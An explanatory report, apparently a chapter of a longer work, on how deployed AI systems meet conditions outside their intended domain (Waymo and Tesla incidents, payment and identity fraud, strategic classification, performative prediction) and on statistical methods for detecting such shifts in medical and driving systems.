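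Waymo's approved domain in California covered freeways without mentioning road works, so it did not prompt the regulator to ask for evidence about them. The domain allowed the cars onto a freeway with a closed lane, although nobody intended them to drive inside that lane.

One of the stated causes was a conflict between two goals, avoiding hazards in the car's own lane and staying out of closed lanes. A car could pass a separate test of each goal and still make the wrong choice when both applied. Listing closed lanes as a separate condition would therefore not have been enough, and testers would have needed a case with both a hazard and a row of cones.

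The cars' difficulty in recognising closures also explains why the restriction had to be so broad. A car cannot follow an instruction to avoid closed lanes if it does not recognise them. The DMV and Waymo therefore based the restriction on whether a road is a freeway, which a map can show. This excludes much driving that was probably safe. Waymo's earlier measures were narrower because they relied partly on advance information about planned works. That approach works only if the information is correct and reaches the cars in time, and it does not cover unplanned police roadblocks.

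The June update clearly did not solve the problem it was meant to solve, but it is difficult to tell how much it helped. Waymo reported 13 events in April and May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November. These totals are hard to compare without the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The cars may have become better at handling road works while meeting more of them.

### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then set off again too early.

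This fault had a more definite starting point, a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how Waymo's system predicts what other road users intend to do. The system already had features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move off to clear the road. This behaviour appeared only with the August release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

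Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, shortly after the company had installed the release widely. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in how often cars passed stopped school buses. On 30 October, Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it finished installing the fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when every affected car already had the new software. The company attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

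The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile documented 19 violations. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the usual school bus pick-up and drop-off times. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email, shows that an NHTSA official asked the company on 24 November whether it had done so. Stopping at those times would have narrowed the domain by time of day, which is easy to enforce, but it would also have excluded many trips that never came near a bus.

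On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the fix was inadequate.

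Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone witnesses it and pursues it. The first case in Waymo's chronology led to no citation, and Austin alone documented more violations than the 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault.

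NHTSA's finding also has limits. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if they had become much rarer. Finding out whether they became rarer would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how often they passed one illegally.

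The original fault is a clear example of a change in the product. School buses, traffic law and the approved domain stayed the same, while a new prediction method altered how an old rule worked. The later incidents may have another cause. Waymo's engineers had noticed an *increased* rate of illegal passes, which suggests that some happened before the August release. If so, the update that removed the August fault would at best have returned the cars to their earlier, imperfect behaviour, unless its other school-bus improvements also helped.

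### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. Waymo later recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other higher-speed roads, where deep water can cause a loss of control.

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this interim remedy as a change to the system's "approved scope of operation". Waymo used weather controls and map changes to avoid places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The cars still responded to water in the same way, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA reminded Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

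As with the freeways, Waymo based the new boundary on something it could identify in advance. It could not list every road that would flood, but it could use forecasts and maps to find where flooding was likely. Unlike in the freeway case, the car had detected the hazard but responded badly to it. Better sensors would not have helped, and a check for floodwater would have prevented the incident only if it had made the car stop.

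Heavy rain is ordinary weather, so this case also seems to be a weakness that the definition had hidden. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, which again suggests that a recent update didn't cause the problem. Waymo's California statement excludes built-up snow and ice but not standing water. A maker can test a car thoroughly in falling rain without learning how it handles a flooded road.

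### Tesla Autopilot outside its stated domain

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but it requires supervision by a human driver, who decides where to switch it on. Tesla's manuals said Autosteer, the steering function, was meant for limited-access highways, which have ramps instead of ordinary junctions. The software also let drivers use it on other roads.

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. A very similar crash killed a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Both roads had crossing traffic, so both crashes happened outside Autopilot's stated domain. After the first crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, recommended that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla argued that this kind of limit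 did not suit a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

Tesla has a point that a supervising driver can judge conditions that no map records. But the two drivers who died did not intervene in time, and a system that works well on most roads encourages people to pay less attention. The boundary was also relatively easy to enforce. General Motors, for example, limits its hands-free Super Cruise system to roads it has mapped for the purpose.

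In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles because Autosteer's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Its software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to the types of road specified in the manual. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query into this remedy, citing crashes in updated cars and its own early tests. The agency also noted that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse.

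Drivers widened the domain in practice, and nothing in the product stopped them, although Tesla had not formally widened it and the world had not changed. The definition was reasonably accurate about where the danger lay. Rewriting the manual would have achieved little, because the car lacked a mechanism to enforce the definition.

### What a good average leaves out

Waymo often answers concerns about particular incidents with its overall safety record. Potter reports the company's figures, which show that over the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. If these figures are even roughly right, the service prevents many injuries, but they do not establish that the cars are safe around freeway road works.

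An overall crash rate depends on the mix of driving conditions, just as the accuracy of the cat and dog classifier depended on the mix of pictures. A condition that makes up a tiny share of the miles has little effect on the overall rate, even if its own crash rate is very high. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, only one of them in a closed work zone. Driverless cars cover the same distance on the same roads and have 180, of which 20 are in closed work zones. The driverless cars then have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human drivers overall, but 20 times as many in closed work zones. These numbers are invented, but Waymo's published percentages don't rule out such a pattern.

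The actual incidents are even less visible in the average, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane events of October and November, so they added nothing to its crash count. Eleven events are also too few to show that the risk is low. If each entry into a closed lane had a chance *q* of causing a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 independent entries would be (1 − q)¹¹, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 24%. The real risk may be far lower, but 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a risk of almost one in four per entry. The evidence is weaker still if several cars entered the same closure, because those entries would not be independent.

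The average also combines risks to different people. A passenger may be safer in a Waymo than in an ordinary taxi, while a road worker behind the cones faces a danger they did not choose and cannot easily avoid.

Waymo's figures do matter in deciding what to restrict. If its cars are as safe overall as it calculates, the case for shutting down the whole service would be weak, because a ban that sends passengers back to human-driven cars could cause more injuries than it prevents. California's order left the service running on ordinary streets. For the freeways, the useful comparison is between Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same freeways, with separate results for road works. The road works comparison would have to count entries into closed lanes as well as crashes, and divide both by the number of closures the cars passed.

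## When people adapt to the system: fraud, evasion and strategic behaviour

Fraudsters adapt to an AI system and try to make it fail, whereas a city redesigning a junction or a hospital buying new scanners has no such aim. Treatment can also change the data that a medical model meets, but only as a by-product of care. People who want a particular output from a system look for conditions that produce it, so the conditions the system meets, A(t), move towards those inside the written domain D but outside the safe set S.

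Average error rates are a poor guide to how a system will perform once people adapt to it. Suppose an identity check wrongly accepts one of a thousand kinds of forgery. If forgers choose among them at random, the check fails 0.1% of the time. Once one forger discovers the kind that works and others copy it, the check may fail most of the time, even though its software has not changed.

### Payment fraud

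When someone in the UK pays by card online, the bank may ask for extra proof that the buyer is the cardholder, often a one-time passcode. Card fraud fell in 2023, and Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* credited the rollout of these checks over the previous two years.

The fall did not last. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, gives yearly figures for "remote purchase" fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post. UK Finance counts each defrauded card as one case, and only if money was lost.

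| Year | Cases | Losses | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.43 million | £412.5 million | £170 |
| 2022 | 2.22 million | £395.7 million | £178 |
| 2023 | 2.13 million | £360.5 million | £169 |
| 2024 | 2.83 million | £412.5 million | £146 |
| 2025 | 3.20 million | £423.5 million | £132 |

Cases rose by 50% between 2023 and 2025, while cards in issue rose by only 5%. UK Finance says that criminals get round the passcodes by tricking customers into revealing them. A correct passcode is now weaker evidence that the customer is making the payment. This is concept shift, because the same input is now more likely to be fraud.

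Which? is a little harsh in now saying that such checks only "briefly deterred" card fraudsters. The average theft became smaller, which UK Finance attributes to the checks. Which? suggests that fraudsters may instead be choosing small transactions to avoid the banks' defences. Under either explanation, the defences limited the value of each theft. Banks also stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, up from 64p in 2023.

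Fraud has also grown where customers make the payment themselves. In a redirection scam, the victim means to pay a real payee, such as a solicitor, but a criminal has supplied different account details. A bank can catch some of these scams by checking the payee's name against the account. Redirection scams caused more than half of the losses from victim-authorised payments in 2020, and just under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but for goods or an investment that does not exist, so a name check finds no mismatch. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Some of that rise may come from scams that took place in earlier years, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what happened. The totals also do not show whether the same criminals moved from one kind of scam to the other.

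### Deepfakes in identity checks

To open an account remotely, a customer often has to photograph an identity document and take a selfie or a short video. Software then judges whether the faces match and whether a real person is present. Fraudsters try to fool this software with deepfakes, which are images or videos of a person made or altered with AI. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) cites findings from Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, that deepfake detections rose by 165% in a year.

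The 165% rise includes only deepfakes that the detector caught. If the detector had improved from catching 40% of deepfakes to 80%, the number of attempts would have risen by only about a third. If it had become worse, attempts would have risen by more than 165%. The count therefore shows that attackers are using deepfakes widely, but it does not measure how many succeed.

Attackers can also avoid the deepfake detector altogether if the face and the document are both real, because there is nothing fake to detect. Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports research by the identity company Socure suggesting that offenders exploit genuine identities to get past traditional checks.

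In both sectors, a new check makes one route harder, and attackers try others until they find one that the check does not cover. The weak point is often a person, such as a customer who reads out a passcode. Attackers learn from every acceptance and refusal, and they copy what works. Some defences last, however. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, because chips made copied cards much harder to use. Criminals now typically use the copies in countries that have not yet adopted chip and PIN.

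### Traffic cones

Some people exploit a system for reasons other than money. In 2023, a San Francisco group opposed to the expansion of robotaxis showed on video that a traffic cone on the bonnet could disable one (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

The tactic is still in use. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who traps Waymo's cars with cones and throws eggs at them. Police believe he has egged the cars at least 30 times since Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Waymo estimated the total cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office has not brought charges, because it found no damage.

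The cars treat cones as the edge of a closed area, as road workers need them to. Improvements like Waymo's June update, which gave construction zones more priority, could also make fake closures more effective. If the cars were more willing to drive past cones, they would be harder to trap but more dangerous to the people working behind the cones. Stopping is probably the right response, even though it strands the passenger and may block the street.

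### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe adaptation as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. Contestant knows the rule and can change an applicant's features from *x* to *y* at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the *y* that gives the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

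Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, so Contestant changes its features only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions on the altered features to match the correct decisions for the original ones.

Their example is a school that considers the number of books in a child's home when admitting pupils, because that number is correlated with success at school. Parents can buy books that nobody will read. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 101 books, and the price of books means that a family will buy at most 49 to get a place. If the school sets the threshold at 101, every home that started with 52 or more books gets in. If it raises the threshold to 150, only homes that started with 101 or more will buy enough to reach it, and every decision is correct again. But families with 101 to 149 books, who deserved a place anyway, now have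 to buy more.

This solution works only while the price of books stays the same. If the price halves, families will buy up to 99 books, and any home that started with at least 51 can reach the required 150. The rule then no longer works, even though the school, the rule and the children haven't changed. Cheap tools for generating fake video may have a similar effect on identity checks.

Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books. For costs in general, finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case, even if Jury knows the correct decision for every applicant.

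They also tested their method on 7,076 user comments from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature, since deleting a link loses income but changing the number of words loses nothing. The comments were real, but the researchers simulated the gaming. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed the features only slightly and the estimates were deliberately wrong. A rough estimate of what attackers lose by changing each feature may therefore be much better than none.

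Many organisations prefer to keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues regard secrecy as a fragile defence, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

### When retraining settles down

An operator can also retrain the model whenever behaviour changes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict, and they treat strategic classification as a special case.

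A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They affect how people behave, and therefore the data that their behaviour produces. Retraining finds the parameters that best fit the data from people's behaviour under the previous model. A model is stable if retraining on the data from its own use gives the same model back.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

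- The sensitivity *e* limits how strongly people respond. If θ moves by a distance *d*, the data move by at most *e* × *d*.
- The curvature γ is the least sharply that the loss, the measure of error, curves upwards around its lowest point.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when θ or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most eβ/γ. Retraining therefore settles on a single stable model if

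e < γ/β

Retraining changes θ less when the loss is sharply curved and more when the population is sensitive to the model. Above the limit, retraining may still converge in some cases, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it can fail to.

As a simple example, suppose the model is a single number θ and the mean of the data is 1 + eθ. The operator refits the model to that mean each round, so the next θ is 1 + eθ. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the limit is e = 1. Starting from 0, e = 0.5 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, converging to 2. With e = 1.2, the sequence is 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without bound. A stable value exists at −5, but each round increases the distance from it by 20%, so retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

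Perdomo and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation based on the records of 18,357 borrowers. Applicants could change three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines. The model stabilized within a few rounds of retraining when applicants responded weakly, but did not stabilize when they responded strongly.

### What the result leaves out

The guarantee needs a loss shaped like a single bowl, but neural networks usually have a more complicated one. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that there is no guarantee if any assumption fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the bowl-shape requirement, but only by changing the assumption about how the data respond.

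Fraud systems usually block or allow a payment at a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can cause a sudden jump in behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case with no stable model. Suppose a bank checks only large payments, so fraudsters switch to small ones. If the bank retrains on recent fraud and checks only small payments, the fraudsters go back to large ones, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

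A model can also stop changing under retraining and still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst available once people have responded to it. A bank's model might perfectly fit the fraud it attracts, even though another model would have attracted less fraud. An operator could easily mistake this stability for success.

An operator who only reacts may also give up an advantage. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that reacting can let the people being classified lead the game. In one of its examples both sides prefer this, but the people being classified there only want a better score. A bank and a thief seem unlikely to share such a preference.

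The theory's biggest omission is attackers who choose the worst case. Sensitivity measures how far the data move as a whole, so a few determined people barely affect it. If one payment in 10,000 moves by a distance of 10 and the rest stay where they are, the data move by only 0.001 on average, yet that one payment may account for all the losses. The theory also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, but real attackers learn and acquire new tools. Finally, retraining needs correct labels, which for an investment scam may arrive years late.

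### A threat model with a review date

A maker cannot list attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it cannot restrict an identity check to genuine documents, because the check exists to catch fake ones. But a written domain can include a threat model, which states which attackers the maker has considered, what they want, what they know, what resources they have, and which of their attacks the system should withstand. The cost function in strategic classification is a simple mathematical version of a threat model.

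For an identity check, the entry might be: "We tested against forgers who can try repeatedly, using stolen photographs and video tools that were on public sale in June 2026. We did not test against customers who help the forger. We will review this by December 2026, or sooner if confirmed fraud doubles." A bank can then see what the test covered and that it needs some other protection against dishonest customers.

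The statement needs a review date because it depends on the attackers' tools and prices, which can change while everything else in the domain stays the same. The payment figures give a rough idea of how often to review. Remote purchase cases were still falling in 2023 and were a third higher a year later, so an annual review would have caught the change, while a five-yearly one could easily have missed it. If the date passes without a review, the existing tests are evidence only of how the system handled attackers at the time of testing.

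Threat models would be easier to compare if makers used the same words for the same attacks. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) describes a taxonomy of selfie fraud that researchers from the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo published for this purpose. Makers may reasonably worry that a detailed threat model would help criminals. They could give the regulator the full version and users a shorter one, but the safety case should still hold if an attacker reads both.

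A robotaxi's threat model could include a person on foot who traps the car with a few traffic cones. The maker would then have to show that a trapped car stays still, calls for help and lets its passenger out safely. Meeting these requirements would not free the car any sooner, and the police and the city's lawyers would still be responsible for stopping the man in Denver.

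## How a shift is detected

A scheduled review can detect a change only when its date arrives, so operators also need earlier signals. The fastest come from the system's own sensors in less than a second. Confirmed outcomes, such as a cancer found months after a scan that the model classified as clear, are the slowest signals but the only ones that measure errors directly.

### Checking the written conditions

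A system can check its written domain while it runs if every condition in it has a measurable limit. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives such limits for automated valet parking. It starts from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by another object, and works back to the events that could cause it and the conditions behind each event. It then gives each condition a unit and a set of ranges. Heavy rain, for example, starts at 0.77 cm an hour, and the worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. The car compares its sensor readings with these ranges as it drives, and a reading outside the domain triggers an alarm. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that such monitors can also detect an approaching limit, so that the vehicle restricts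 its operation before it becomes unsafe.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used an algorithm to refine the limits based on simulated drives. One resulting rule, for fast driving in very heavy rain, puts visibility of up to about 2.6 km inside the domain and better visibility outside it. Clearer air is unlikely to make the car less safe, so the rule probably reflects gaps in the simulations. Engineers should check such limits before using them in a car.

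The check also depends on the sensors. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out the steps for automated trucks that drive between depots. The truck must measure each condition correctly, detect that it has left its domain, and carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. If it classifies heavy snow as light snow, the later steps never begin, so the operator has to track how often the snow detector misses snow. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes was partly a failure of this kind. A check of written conditions also cannot catch a condition that nobody wrote down, such as the scanner software in Aberdeen.

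### Unfamiliar inputs and doubtful answers

An out-of-distribution monitor compares each new input with the training data instead of the written domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a trained model only approximates its domain, and that an input can be inside the domain but unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a simple monitor for medical scans. Software reduces each scan to a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average training scan. It raises an alarm if that distance differs from the usual distance by more than three standard deviations.

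Other monitors look for signs of trouble in the model's response. Dario and colleagues compared all three approaches on their runway images. Their first monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the landing cone. The second rejected images with extreme brightness, colour saturation, pixel variety or number of edges. The third examined values from the model's last layer and rejected those outside the ranges typical of correct answers.

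| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Share of the model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Landing cone | 20.5% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar images | 19.1% | 20% |
| Model's internal values | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors. By that standard, the first two monitors were barely better than chance on ordinary images, while the third was about twice as good. Together, the three monitors cut the errors that got through from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. The model was still wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted.

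The ranking changed when the researchers degraded the images. Under heavy noise, the unfamiliar-image monitor rejected every image, while the monitor of internal values caught only 6% of the errors. The landing-cone check could not respond because it uses only the aircraft's position and tilt. But under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the unfamiliar-image monitor caught only about 16% of errors. Combining monitors makes sense when they fail on different inputs, although their false alarms also add up.

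Hospitals usually cannot examine the inner workings of a commercial product. Fang, Johnston and colleagues therefore trained five models of their own to find bleeding in brain scans and counted how many agreed with an FDA-cleared commercial product on each scan (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). Across 2,919 scans, the product was wrong in 9% of cases where all five models agreed with it and in 35% of the rest.

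This is a useful difference, but the five models gave the same wrong answer as the product on 138 scans, nearly a quarter of its errors. Most of these scans showed either a very small bleed or something that closely resembled one. The warnings were also less useful where bleeding was rare. At 5% prevalence, warnings about scans that the product had called clear produced false alarms in 1.4% of cases and improved accuracy by only 0.4%.

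### Testing a batch of inputs

One unusual scan may mean nothing, so statistical tests compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a measure of similarity between two inputs, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference batch) + (average similarity within the recent batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

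If all three averages are 0.60, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0, and the batches look alike. Suppose a hospital then buys a new scanner. The new images' average similarity to each other is still 0.60, but their average similarity to the old images falls to 0.45. The result rises to 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.30.

The operator also has to know how large a value could arise by chance. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, took 200 reference X-rays and 200 recent ones, shuffled them into two random groups, and recalculated the value. They repeated this 999 times. If fewer than about 5% of the shuffles gave a value as large as the unshuffled one, the test raised an alarm. With this threshold, the test gives a false alarm about one time in 20 when nothing has changed, so a hospital that ran it daily on fresh batches could expect a false alarm roughly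 every three weeks.

Small batches have the opposite problem, which is that a test can miss real shifts. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) artificially raised the proportion of men among chest X-ray patients. With 4,000 images, their test detected a 40% increase, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months. Sensitivity also varied between age groups for reasons the researchers could not explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65.

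### Testing the outputs

The same test works on a model's outputs, which are simpler than images. Subasri and colleagues applied MMD to the risks of death predicted by their Toronto model. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they moved a 14-day window through the same period. Shorter windows can reveal brief shifts that longer ones hide, but they contain fewer cases.

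A sequential test avoids the choice of window by updating a score after every case. The best-known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe for monitoring surgeons. Let θ₀ be the normal rate of some event and θ₁ the rate that should cause an alarm. The score starts at 0 and changes after each case:

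- if the event occurs, add log(θ₁/θ₀)
- if it does not, add log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative when θ₁ is the higher rate
- if the score is now below 0, set it back to 0

The alarm sounds when the score passes a chosen limit. The score cannot go below 0, so a long run of good results cannot offset a later run of bad ones.

In Aberdeen, the event could be a recommendation to recall a woman for more tests. With a normal rate of 10% and an alarm rate of 20%, each recall adds 0.69 to the score and each woman not recalled subtracts 0.12. At a true rate of 10%, the score tends to fall back to 0. At 30%, which is typical of the months after the scanners' upgrade, it rises by about 0.125 per woman and passes a limit of 5 after roughly 40 women. At that limit, a false alarm would occur only once in several thousand women. A lower limit detects a shift sooner but causes more false alarms.

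CUSUM can also monitor the results of another test. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* describes a version that tracks successive MMD values from cough recordings to find when a drift began.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran CUSUM charts on two commercial products that read chest X-rays, using past images from an NHS trust. They adjusted the expected rate of each finding for patients' age and sex. Most findings stayed stable, but four charts raised an alarm, including one for a product that had begun to report masses in the middle of the chest more often. They did not correct for the number of charts they ran, so some of these alarms may be due to chance.

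A change in outputs can also be correct, as when a good model reports more pneumonia during an epidemic. Neither kind of test detects a shift in which the correct answers change but the inputs and outputs do not, as with the new threshold for high blood pressure.

### When drift and accuracy come apart

Kore and colleagues used COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They used a model that checks for 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after the disease arrived. The model's average AUROC barely changed during the first wave, but a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the new disease after a delay.

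The alarm may not have been false, because the average covered 14 conditions, and in the researchers' later experiments the results for single conditions changed more than the averages did. But the alarm shows only that something had changed, not that the model had become unsafe. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift tests to decide when to pay experts to label new cases, which seems sensible.

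Badea and colleagues compared tests for shifts in a model's inputs and outputs. They first altered the internal numbers that two chest X-ray models use to represent the input image, in a direction that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The MMD test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and the test on outputs raised none. They then degraded real images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%.

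The main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. The size of the input change predicted this harm no better than a simple average from other kinds of degradation. The change in the model's average probabilities predicted it best, but poorly predicted the drop in AUROC. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a test.

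Accuracy can also fall without triggering an input alarm. In another experiment, Badea and colleagues made six changes that pushed the outputs of two other models away from their original values. The input test detected none of these changes, but the output test detected the four larger ones, which also worsened the Brier score.

The changes were artificial, and the first two models failed the researchers' minimum standard for accuracy. The second pair passed a slightly lower standard and gave the same basic result, so weak models are unlikely to explain that result.

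### Waiting for the truth

Measuring accuracy directly requires the correct answers, which can take days or weeks to arrive. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with no changes to the models. The correct answers arrived within 1 to 3 days for a model that predicted transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic tool in outpatient clinics.

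The choice of measure affected the delay too. Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual ones. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. One measure of calibration, the calibration slope, should be close to 1. For the intensive-care model, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months, while the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. Later the slope fell to 0.71 and the AUROC to 0.78. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the shift late. By contrast, the imaging model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, and its calibration suffered less than that of the intensive-care model.

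Kopanitsa also found that missing and late inputs tended to increase before or alongside the loss of calibration. Hospitals can count these inputs without waiting for any diagnosis. The study covers only four systems and cannot prove that the missing data caused the decline, but counting blank fields takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

The correct answer is never recorded for some cases. Doctors usually order further tests for patients whom a model flags, but may order none for those it clears. Without those tests, the cases the model missed stay out of the records, and its sensitivity looks higher than it is.

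### How many cases it takes

Even prompt and complete answers may be too few. Suppose a model's sensitivity was 90% at approval and the hospital wants to notice if it falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed positive cases it needs is approximately

n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

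where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for those two chances. Only patients who have the disease count towards the 69. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 1,400 patients, and if 1% have it, about 6,900.

A small hospital that examines 200 patients a month would need seven months at 5% prevalence, or almost three years at 1%, to collect the 69 positive cases required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If sensitivity had fallen that far, the model would have missed about 14 of those cases instead of the expected 7. By then the scanner, the model or the patients may have changed again. To detect a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, the hospital would need about 250 positive cases, or 25,000 patients at 1% prevalence.

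The problem remains with CUSUM. If the hospital uses it to track misses, with a normal rate of 10%, an alarm rate of 20% and the same limit of 5, detecting the fall would take roughly 100 positive cases on average. That is more than 69 because the hospital checks after every case, so the limit has to be high enough to keep false alarms rare.

A change in how cars handle rare road events is even harder to detect, because the acceptable failure rate is much lower. Suppose cars mishandle one closed lane in 1,000, and the maker wants to know if this rate doubles. With the same two chances, it would need roughly 9,000 encounters with closed lanes. If a car meets one every 10,000 miles, that is 90 million miles of driving. Makers therefore need to test rare conditions in simulations and staged trials, and to investigate single failures instead of waiting for a trend.

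A carmaker can pool encounters from all cars running the same software, although each new release gives it less reason to count the older encounters. Hospitals can pool their cases too, but a combined average may hide a failure at one site.

### When staff act on the alert

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines how treatment prompted by a model's warnings distorts continuous monitoring. Its example is a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can book follow-up appointments. If the appointments work, the model's warnings seem correct less often and its predictions of no return seem correct more often.

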